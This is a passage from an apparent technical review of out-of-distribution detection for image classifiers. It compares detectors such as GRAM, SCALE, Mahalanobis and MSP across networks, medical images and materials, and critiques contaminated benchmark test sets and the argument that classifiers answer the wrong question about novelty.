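| Interaction of network and detector | 21.05 |
| Network | 9.69 |
| Interaction of all three | 8.66 |
| Detector | 7.08 |
| Interaction of detector and category | 5.30 |
| Interaction of network and category | 3.39 |
| Unexplained | 10.62 |

The interaction between network and detector explains three times as much of the variation as the detector alone. With so many combinations, noise would give this interaction some share of the variation, but the paper's F-value of 8.47 implies that this share would be only about 2.5%. The interaction of all three factors, which Krumpl and colleagues also describe as non-trivial, explains 8.66% of the variation, but its F-value is only 1.16, so noise alone would account for about 7.5 percentage points of that.

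The OOD category explains a large share of the variation mostly because the near-OOD sets are hard for every detector. Without those sets, the category explains only about 7% of the variation, and the interaction of network and detector explains about a third. This second analysis is more relevant to inputs unrelated to the training data, and the choice of network matters even more in it.

### When better classifiers make worse detectors

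Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers tended to be better at detecting foreign inputs only up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, about 76%. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 at or above it.

The rise comes mainly from the adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to cause misclassification. The network trained on the most strongly altered images had an accuracy of 54.55% and an average AUROC of about 71% across all detectors and test sets. A network from the same series trained on unaltered images had an accuracy of 75.90% and an average AUROC of 88.90%.

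The correlation of −0.08 makes the fall look negligible, probably because it pools results from very different detectors and test sets. The fall is clearer in the averages for each network. The nine networks with an accuracy above 79% average an AUROC of 82%, and the best of them reaches 86.74%, still below the ordinary network's 88.90%.

Some training recipes designed for high accuracy make detection especially worse. The table shows the FPR95 on iNaturalist. CutMix pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the patch's area. The TorchVision 2 recipe combines MixUp and CutMix with further regularization.

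| Training recipe | ID accuracy, % | FPR95 of largest logit, % | FPR95 of ReAct, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 76.19 | 30.62 | 16.75 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 57.70 | 40.46 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 70.93 | 58.51 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 77.52 | 88.55 |

With the most accurate of these networks, ReAct accepts almost nine in ten foreign photographs. Krumpl and colleagues found that the three newer training recipes compress the features, making the vectors shorter and less varied. With TorchVision 2, the share of activations close to zero is more than a hundred times higher. This compression changes the activation pattern that ReAct relies on.

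High accuracy itself doesn't seem to be the cause, and the choice of augmentation matters more. AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of the same image, raised accuracy to 77.63%, slightly more than MixUp did. Its average AUROC was 89.72%, compared with 84.13% for MixUp.

Another reason very inaccurate classifiers do badly with some detectors is that misclassified images count for more in their AUROC. The AUROC for all ID images is the average of the AUROCs for correctly classified and misclassified images, weighted by how common each is. Krumpl and colleagues report both values for three detectors, over all networks and categories.

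| AUROC against foreign images, % | Correctly classified ID images | Misclassified ID images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 |
| KNN | 89.13 | 83.96 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 |

MSP gives low confidence to images the classifier gets wrong, so it often flags them as foreign. Its overall result is therefore worse when the classifier is less accurate. The score from GRAM, an older detector, does not depend on whether the classifier was right.

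### Which detectors hold up

Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 detectors on each network by average AUROC, then averaged the ranks. SCALE came first with a mean rank of 5.15 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 6.22), and GRAM had a mean rank of 6.54 (5.84 to 7.24). The other leaders were ASH, NNGuide and fDBD. NNGuide adjusts the energy score by similarity to stored training features, and fDBD measures the distance to the boundaries between classes. MSP was among the weaker methods.

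Even the winner therefore places only about fifth on average. Judging by the width of the intervals, SCALE's rank also typically differs from its mean by about four places from one network to the next, and GRAM's by fewer than three. SCALE does extremely well on networks like the original ResNet-50 but can be mediocre on others. GRAM's average AUROC over all the networks was only 1.74 points lower than on the original.

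The confidence intervals are computed as if the 56 networks were independent, but many are closely related. The 15 from the adversarial series differ only in how strongly their training images were altered. They make up more than a quarter of the collection, although few people would deploy such a network. With a different mix of networks, GRAM could rank ahead of SCALE.

SCALE also benefited from real outliers, because Krumpl and colleagues chose its percentile separately for each network using a validation set that includes OOD images. GRAM had no settings to tune in their experiments. GRAM's result is arguably more impressive for someone who has an unusual classifier and no OOD images.

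### How GRAM works, and why it recovered

GRAM, which Sastry and Oore introduced in 2020, looks at which features occur together in an image. A layer of a convolutional network has many channels, each of which responds to some pattern at every position in the image. GRAM arranges the responses in a matrix F with one row per channel and one column per position, and computes

Gᵖ = (Fᵖ (Fᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p)

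for several powers p, applying the powers to each entry separately. With p = 1, each entry of G multiplies the responses of two channels at every position and adds up the products. Higher powers give more weight to strong responses.

For each class, GRAM records the smallest and largest value of every entry over the training images. It then compares a new image's entries with the ranges for its predicted class. Only entries outside their range add to the suspicion score, each by its distance from the range divided by the absolute value of the limit it crossed. GRAM totals these deviations within each of several layers, divides each total by its usual value on ID images, and adds the results to get the final score.

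Suppose one channel responds to fur and another to stripes, and the image has three positions. A cat produces the responses (2, 1, 0) for fur and (0, 1, 2) for stripes, so the entry for this pair is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. If the entry ranged from 0 to 4 across the training cats, it adds nothing to this cat's score. A patch of striped fabric that the classifier takes for a cat might produce (2, 2, 2) in both channels. The entry is 12, and the deviation is (12 − 4)/4 = 2. The entry is above the training range even though neither channel exceeds its usual maximum.

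GRAM ranks low in OpenOOD's published comparison, though in the first version it came first in one far-OOD test, with handwritten digits as the ID data. Instead of OpenOOD's code for GRAM, Krumpl and colleagues used a modified version of an earlier project's software because its implementation follows the details of the original method and uses the intermediate layers. A faulty implementation could plausibly explain GRAM's low ranking in OpenOOD, but they do not compare the two implementations on the same network.

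Their tests also suit GRAM in other ways. Two of the four categories consist of digits, clothing and simple artificial images, which OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark leaves out. Krumpl and colleagues point to earlier evidence that a network's early layers separate such images more easily than its last layer, and most of the other detectors use only the last layer. The large number of unusual networks also hurts GRAM's competitors more than it hurts GRAM. The new code may explain much of the recovery, but only running both versions on OpenOOD's own ResNet-50 would show whether it does.

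### Classifiers trained on wrong labels

The modified software comes from *A noisy elephant in the room* by Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), who studied how detectors perform when some of the classifier's training labels are wrong. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with labels from crowd workers, and Clothing1M, a set of product photographs with labels from shopping websites. They also added artificial errors at the same rates as the real ones. Training with three architectures, three seeds and two stopping points gave 396 classifiers, on which they tested 20 post-hoc detectors.

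Even fairly rare label errors hurt detection. With 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC over all detectors and classifiers fell by more than 5 points. The table shows each detector's median result over seven foreign datasets, using the architecture, seed and stopping point that worked best for that detector.

| Best-case AUROC, % | CIFAR-10, correct labels | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | Clothing1M, correct labels | Clothing1M, 38% wrong |
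| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRAM | 94.45 | 88.60 | 91.04 | 89.07 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 96.07 | 86.74 | 87.12 | 90.98 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 92.57 | 82.95 | 95.36 | 95.44 |
| KNN | 93.63 | 86.30 | 85.32 | 85.50 |
| MSP | 91.34 | 82.48 | 77.57 | 66.02 |

GRAM has the best total over all 22 sets of labels. MSP does worst when the classifier makes many mistakes. MSP's median AUROC for telling misclassified ID images from foreign ones was about 50%, no better than guessing. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that only GRAM, ViM and the two Mahalanobis detectors had a median of at least 60% on this task.

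These are best cases, so they overstate what a user could expect. GRAM and the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector did well only with a ResNet-18. With the other two architectures, a small transformer and a network without convolutions or attention, they often scored below 50%.

GRAM's 94.45% on CIFAR-10 doesn't settle the question about its code, because the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector also scores much higher in the same column (92.57%) than on OpenOOD's far-OOD sets (73.90%). Using different foreign images and picking the best of 18 classifiers may therefore account for a large part of GRAM's improvement as well.

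### Medical images

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 post-hoc detectors on medical images. They trained three classifiers: a ResNet-50 that detects dividing cells in stained tissue, a ResNet-18 that recognizes instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and a three-dimensional network that distinguishes Alzheimer's patients from healthy people in brain MRI scans. The far-OOD images are also medical but come from a different field: other kinds of cell samples for the tissue classifier, bowel polyps and eye operations for the surgery classifier, and MRI scans of hearts and abdomens for the brain classifier.

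The last column shows the results that Gutbrod and colleagues give for OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark.

| Far-OOD AUROC, % | Tissue | Surgery | Brain MRI | ImageNet-1K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 100.00 | 98.50 | 100.00 | 74.51 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 90.91 | 51.47 | 100.00 | 74.25 |
| ViM | 84.78 | 55.34 | 100.00 | 92.68 |
| KNN | 90.18 | 37.75 | 100.00 | 90.18 |
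| SCALE | 82.03 | 46.83 | 98.23 | 96.53 |
| ASH | 82.70 | 65.08 | 91.48 | 96.47 |
| ReAct | 84.86 | 25.89 | 77.53 | 93.67 |
| MSP | 80.91 | 32.51 | 78.45 | 85.23 |

The ranking on medical images is almost the reverse of the ranking on ImageNet. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, one of the worst on ImageNet, wins or ties for first on all three medical benchmarks. SCALE leads on ImageNet but is 18 points behind on the tissue benchmark and 52 behind on the surgery benchmark. It loses its lead over the distance methods but still beats MSP, the oldest baseline, on all three.

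The Mahalanobis result looks like a vindication of the 2018 paper, but the tissue benchmark suggests a less flattering explanation. Besides the far-OOD images, it has slides that differ from the training slides in known ways:

| Slides compared with the training slides | Multi-layer Mahalanobis AUROC, % |
| --- | --- |
| Same cancer, different scanner (two sets) | 98.56 and 99.82 |
| Different cancer and different scanner or staining (five sets) | 98.95 to 99.71 |
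| Different cancer, same scanner, laboratory and staining (two sets) | 71.50 and 73.78 |

The detector recognizes images from a different scanner almost perfectly, even when the cancer is the same, but misses far more when only the cancer changes. It is still the best available, since no other detector exceeds 65% on those two sets, but most of its near-perfect results probably come from differences in equipment. This fits its ImageNet results, which are 93.30% on textures and only 56.42% on photographs of living things.

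Whether a detector should flag images from an unfamiliar scanner depends on its purpose. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that a medical detector should, because a classifier trained on little data may not work on those images. A hospital that bought a new scanner for the same type of patient would then get a warning for nearly every image. Most OOD researchers follow a convention that would count all of those warnings as false alarms.

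On the surgery benchmark, MSP, KNN and ReAct score far below 50%, which means they rate images of polyps and eye operations as closer to the training data than images of gallbladder surgery. All the ID test images come from a single video that the classifier never trained on. The classifier's predictions may be uncertain on that video, which would make the ID images look like outliers. With only one ID test video, it is hard to know whether the same would happen with another patient.

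All three benchmarks are small, with between 181 and 427 ID test images, and the far-OOD group for brain scans contains fewer than 50 scans. Each classifier also comes from one training run, so given the experiments of Szyc and colleagues, a gap of a few points between two detectors is weak evidence that one is better. The gaps in the surgery column are much larger, but the seed's effect on KNN was also much larger than a few points.

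Gutbrod and colleagues tuned one setting of the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector on validation outliers, the size of the pixel shift. The best value was zero on tissue and brain scans, so the tuning can't explain the detector's success there.

### Materials

Detectors designed for image classifiers can fail completely on other kinds of data. Researchers tested 15 post-hoc detectors on graph neural networks, which represent a material as a graph of atoms and predict properties such as its stability. The detectors had to flag materials whose composition or structure differed from those in training. Over 264 combinations of network, task and type of shift, with three training seeds, all 15 detectors had an AUROC of around 50%, which is chance level.

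The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the networks' features, using labeled examples of familiar and foreign materials. In some cases the classifiers could tell the two apart, so the features contained the necessary information but the detectors failed to use it. In other cases the classifiers failed too, so no detector relying on those features could have succeeded.

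## Whether the far test sets measure novelty

Nearly all the image rankings so far depend on a handful of foreign image sets, and some of these contain objects from classes the classifier was trained on. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each foreign set commonly used with ImageNet-1K. They found that 59.5% of the sampled images from Places, one of the four sets used for most of the CLIP results, showed something from an ImageNet-1K class.

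### Known objects in the foreign images

Some of this contamination is visible from the category names. ImageNet has classes for hay and honeycombs, which overlap with the hayfield category in Places and the "honeycombed" category in Textures. Other cases, such as a table knife beside a plate or a plane in a photograph of the sky, can be found only by looking at the pictures.

This problem also affected CIFAR-10, for which the OpenOOD organizers removed 2,508 overlapping images. It was smaller there because finding test images that avoid ten classes is much easier than finding ones that avoid a thousand.

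The last column of the table gives the calculated AUROC of an ideal detector that flags every truly foreign image and treats images with known objects like any other ID image. If a share c of the foreign set shows known objects, that AUROC is 1 − c/2.

| Foreign set for ImageNet-1K | Images with a known object, % | AUROC of the ideal detector, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5 | 70.3 |
| Species | 57.0 | 71.5 |
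| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 79.2 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 87.2 |
| Textures without four overlapping categories | 20.0 | 90.0 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 89.9 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 97.6 |
| iNaturalist | 2.5 | 98.8 |

OpenOOD's far group for ImageNet consists of iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. If its copies contain the same shares of images with known objects, the ideal detector would average 95.4% with the cleaner version of Textures and 94.5% with the full one. SCALE reaches 96.53% and AdaSCALE 97.27%. Samples of 400 images leave an uncertainty of a little under a point, which is too small to explain AdaSCALE's excess, so AdaSCALE must be rejecting many images that do contain a known object. This matters little when the object is a piece of honeycomb filling the frame, but it means a detector gains the last few points on this benchmark by missing known objects.

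The older group of test sets has the same problem, but worse. On Places, the ideal detector would have an FPR95 of about 57%, because it would accept 95% of the images with known objects. Its average FPR95 over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures would be at least 21%, even if SUN contained no known objects. The best CLIP detector's reported average is lower, at 15.52%. Meza De la Jara and colleagues, who obtained it, describe their Places images as filtered to remove overlap with the ID classes and Textures as disjoint from those classes. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, a 2026 paper on detection under covariate shift, describes ImageNet-O as semantically distinct from the ID classes.

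Contamination lowers every method's score, and it also penalizes better classifiers. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox with oranges, a training class, in the background. A vision transformer recognized the oranges with high confidence, which the benchmark scored as a missed outlier. A ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey but was credited with detecting an outlier because its confidence was low.

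The contaminated images also made the Mahalanobis detector's advantage over MSP look smaller than it was. When they were removed from Species, a collection of wildlife photographs, the transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance. On Places it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively.

NINCO was built as a replacement. Its creators chose 64 foreign classes and inspected every image themselves, dropping any in which a known object was even partly visible. They also went by an ImageNet class's name rather than its formal definition, so a Sumatran orangutan doesn't count as foreign even though the definition of the orangutan class names only the Bornean species. OpenOOD uses NINCO in its near group, so the far group has no set checked this carefully.

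Another error is to test on a "foreign" class that was in the training data. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) traced an AUROC of 32.6% on a document benchmark to this error. The same detector scored 91.1% once the class was removed from training. His test for the error flags a class if a linear classifier trained with labels separates it almost perfectly from the rest while every ordinary detector stays below 65%. Across 24 standard pairs of datasets, the test flagged no far-OOD pairs and only one pair overall, CIFAR-10 as the foreign set for CIFAR-100, which he considers a hard pair rather than a leak. The test can't find known objects in foreign photographs, so this result doesn't show that Places or Textures is free of them.

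### Resized images and other shortcuts

A foreign set can contain no known objects and still be too easy. Zhang and colleagues, for example, exclude the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because of their visible artifacts. Careless shrinking can cause such artifacts. If software keeps only one pixel in ten, for instance, smooth outlines turn jagged. A detector that responded only to jagged outlines would then separate these images from CIFAR photographs regardless of what either set showed.

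One control is to put images of the known classes through the same processing. If the detector also flags badly resized images of cats, it is detecting the resizing rather than a new subject. The medical results came close to this control, since the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector flagged slides of the same cancer from another scanner almost perfectly.

The early Mahalanobis and G-ODIN results relied partly on resized sets, which some researchers still use despite warnings. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) include resized LSUN among their six out-of-distribution test sets for CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure scored almost perfectly on those six sets but struggled on larger benchmarks. Wang, Vaze and Han attribute most of its success to another shortcut, the overlap in feature space between the training outliers and the test outliers.

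### Far by content and far by difficulty

Zhang and colleagues chose the far sets for CIFAR by their content, but those for ImageNet by how easily existing detectors handled them. A high far-OOD average on ImageNet therefore can't show that detectors work well on very unfamiliar images, though it is often taken to. The inference is circular, because a set on which detectors did badly would have gone into the near group. On CIFAR-100, where the sets were grouped by content, MSP does worse on the far group than on the near one. The ImageNet grouping makes such a result unlikely.

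Contamination probably also affected the sorting. Even the ideal detector would reach only 79.2% on SSB-hard, which is in the near group, while two of the three far sets are the cleanest in the table. But NINCO is clean and still hard, so contamination is not the only difference between the groups.

The far average can still be used to compare detectors, since all are tested on the same images. But the choice of test sets favors new methods that resemble those used to sort the sets.

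Simple artificial images like those in Müller and Hein's tests are far from ImageNet by any reasonable definition. When Bitterwolf and colleagues tried such images on a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, ViM accepted every black, white and grey one, while MSP accepted none. A covered lens produces a black image, so this failure could easily occur in practice. ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and its relative version each accepted more than 10% of the images of several kinds with at least 21 of 26 networks. Yet ViM clearly beats MSP on OpenOOD's far group for ImageNet.

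### Full-spectrum testing

In ordinary tests, the ID images come from the same source as the training data, so a detector can do well by flagging anything that looks unusual, whatever it shows. Full-spectrum testing removes this advantage, because the detector also has to accept unusual pictures of the known classes, called shifted images. OpenOOD takes some of these from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. The rest come from ImageNet-R, which has drawings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-V2, which has new photographs collected in the same way as the originals. There are about 50,000 shifted images in total, compared with 45,000 ordinary ones. Since AUROC averages over the ID images, we can use these counts to estimate roughly how each detector does on the shifted images alone.

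| Far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K, % | Standard | Full-spectrum | Shifted ID images only (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 85.23 | 72.32 | 61 |
| GradNorm | 90.25 | 83.49 | 77 |
| SHE | 90.92 | 83.04 | 76 |

GradNorm scores an image by the size of the gradients it produces, and SHE compares the image's features with those of training images from each class. Both methods lose much less than MSP, but on CIFAR-10 GradNorm reaches only 57.55% on the far group, little better than chance.

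For MSP, the same calculation gives 47% when shifted images are compared with the near group. So on average, MSP rates a drawing or blurred photograph of a known class as slightly more suspicious than a photograph of an unknown class.

Data augmentation helps in standard tests but has mixed effects in full-spectrum tests on the far sets. DeepAugment raised MSP's result to 75.40%, while PixMix lowered GradNorm's to 70.00%.

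Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector should accept the shifted images, both because a blurred dog is by convention still a dog and because flagging an image stops the classifier from using whatever ability it has to handle it. That ability is modest, since accuracy falls from 76.18% to 54.35% when the shifted images are added to the test, which implies that the classifier gets only about 35% of them right. Refusing to classify them would therefore prevent more wrong answers than it would lose correct ones. Full-spectrum results are the right ones for someone who wants to find new kinds of object, but they can penalize a detector meant to prevent errors.

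### ImageNet-OOD: new classes in a familiar style

The opposite approach is to keep the style constant and change only the subject. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, assembled 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, the parent collection of ImageNet-1K, so both sets were collected the same way. They left out every class above or below an ImageNet-1K class in the WordNet hierarchy. They also left out all living things, because those categories overlap in ways the hierarchy doesn't record. "Herbivore", for instance, contains pictures of cattle. They spent 20 hours choosing classes by eye and another six removing mislabeled images.

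The table shows AUROCs averaged over 13 convolutional networks. In the last column, the in-distribution images are ImageNet-R's drawings and other renditions of known classes.

| AUROC, % | ImageNet-1K vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Largest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
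| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 35.0 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD that lead disappears, and no detector in the study beats MSP by as much as one point. In the last column, every detector scores below 50%, with MSP the closest to it, so the newer detectors are more likely than MSP to flag a drawing of a known class ahead of a photograph of an unknown one.

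The gains lost between the first two columns could be due to style or to how unusual the subjects are, because OpenImage-O may differ from ImageNet-OOD in both. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each and used an independent network to measure each subset's distance from ImageNet-1K. At equal distances, energy, ViM and ReAct still detected ImageNet-R's renditions more easily than ImageNet-OOD's new classes.

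A second experiment used five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has not learned any classes, so a detector attached to it should score about 50% on every test set. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged blurred photographs as outliers and accepted noisy ones as familiar. These scores therefore partly measure low-level image statistics unrelated to training.

This agrees with the G-ODIN experiment on DomainNet, where line drawings of known classes were almost as easy to detect as drawings of unknown ones. A detector that reacts to style will still catch close-ups of fabric or handwritten digits because they look different, and the far-OOD score correctly reflects this. But the same detector can wrongly flag a familiar object in an unfamiliar style, which the standard far-OOD test never checks.

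Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) say in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that even ImageNet-OOD may retain some difference in style. They found their own out-of-class images in ImageNet-1K's validation set, among 2,597 pictures that an earlier relabeling project had failed to assign to any class. Of these, 655 showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that had been labeled as an electric ray. Another 962 showed a known class, and the annotators could not settle the other 980.

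Mistakenly including these 655 images among the 50,000 ID images would lower a perfect detector's AUROC by only about 0.7 points. Used as a foreign test set, however, they are extremely hard. The best pairing of a supervised network and a detector accepted 64.4% of them at the usual threshold, and no pairing of any kind got below 51%. Human annotators had already mistaken these images for known classes, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difficulty comes from the matching style and how much from the resemblance to those classes.

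### The wrong-questions argument

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on known classes is the wrong tool for finding unknown ones, so better test sets would not resolve their objection. They make this argument in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, an extended version of their conference paper *Position* (2025).

They argue that training a network to sort cats from dogs only rewards learning features that differ between the two. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, with cats at (−1, 0) and dogs at (1, 0). The network can sort them perfectly using only the first number. An airplane at (1, 10) then has the same feature as a dog, so no score computed from that feature can distinguish them. This includes MSP and energy, because they are computed from the logits, which are computed from the features.

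Even when a network's features distinguish foreign inputs from the training data, a distance-based detector still needs a weight for each direction in feature space. The best weights depend on the foreign inputs, which were not available when the detector was built.

They object that confidence and other logit-based scores measure uncertainty about which known label is correct. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse can leave the classifier torn between two correct labels, although it is an ordinary ID image. An airplane that shares a dog's features can get a confident label. Both cases are common enough to matter, and more training data doesn't remove the mismatch between label uncertainty and novelty.

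Bayes' rule gives the argument a more general form. The probability that x is foreign depends on the ratio

p(x | foreign) / p(x)

and ID data says nothing about the numerator. This is also their objection to density models, which estimate only how probable x is under the training data.

### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues tested the cat-and-dog case with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks. With dogs as the foreign class, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance, because the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'.

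For ImageNet-1K they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labeled features of both ID and foreign images. They count any errors the oracle makes as irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was still above 5% of AUROC with the largest DINOv2 model. They also restricted the Mahalanobis detector to the directions that worked best for a particular foreign set, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist, as the second premise predicts.

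One test of the claim about uncertainty used ImageNet photographs to which human annotators had given several correct labels. Logit-based scores separated these from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. The scores were close to chance at detecting images from the "striped" category of Textures, which are outliers that the classifier often labels confidently.

Over 14 networks and three foreign sets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. Some of these figures look high for far-OOD sets. For example, a ResNet-50 scored by its largest logit accepted 70.0% of iNaturalist images as in-distribution. Krumpl and colleagues had found rates from 31% to 78%, depending on the training recipe, so the choice of weights could explain the high figure. A different selection of iNaturalist images could also explain it.

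Most of the usual remedies helped only in part:

- Adding the Mahalanobis and MSP scores together improved detection on Textures for some networks, but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.
- Outlier exposure improved detection on most foreign sets for CIFAR-10, though not on handwritten digits. It also cost more than 10% in accuracy on shifted images of the known classes.
- A network with an extra "unknown" class, trained on cups and skyscrapers, recognized bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters and mice. Its known classes were keyboards and porcupines.
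- A Bayesian last layer became less useful as ID data accumulated, because the network grew surer of its weights while the foreign classes stayed just as foreign.

An evaluation with the language model BART is less convincing. The model predicted whether one sentence follows from another, and logit-based scores accepted at least 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI. SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so by this field's usual convention its examples are in-distribution and accepting them is correct.

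### Replies to the argument

Under the first premise, training doesn't guarantee that a network learns more than the minimum, but networks often do. In the example with two numbers, adding trucks at (1, 5) would force the network to use the second number, and the airplane at (1, 10) would no longer look like a dog. A thousand classes require far more features than two or three do. Li and colleagues themselves recommend pretraining on many classes but note that it doesn't remove the problem.

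They also found that detection on ImageNet-OOD improves sharply when pretraining includes ImageNet-21K, which supplied the test set's images. The network may therefore be recognizing what it was trained on. On NINCO, however, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the change in detection was not substantially different for foreign classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K than for those that don't. Better features may therefore explain much of the improvement on NINCO.

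The oracle results can also be read more favorably. An error of 5% means a linear classifier reached an AUROC of about 95%, so the features contain most of the necessary information. Calling the error "irreducible" is also too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might extract more from the same features. Balachandran found a similar gap across 19 settings without the leak, where a classifier with labels reached 87% to 100% and no ordinary detector matched it. This counts against the claim that the information is usually missing, but it supports the second premise, that a detector can't determine which information to use.

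The strongest evidence against the pessimistic conclusion is how well classifier features do on far-OOD images. LogitNorm reaches 96.74% on CIFAR-10 without using any outliers, on test sets that Zhang and colleagues chose for their content rather than for being easy. On ImageNet, VNS reaches 96.07% with settings tuned only on noise. Li and colleagues concede that such methods sometimes get reasonable results, and that combined scores work well on far sets such as Textures. A detector can be useful without measuring novelty directly if what it responds to usually occurs together with novelty.

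The clearest far-OOD failure that Li and colleagues report is also doubtful, because some of the confident labels they count as errors may be right. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the "striped" category as an example of contamination, because its pictures often show zebra stripes and zebra is an ImageNet class.

A good average across the far test sets doesn't guarantee that a detector will work on the next kind of input. The features that separate digits from animals may not separate a black frame from an animal. Detectors can fail badly, as they did on the networks for materials, where every detector did no better than chance.
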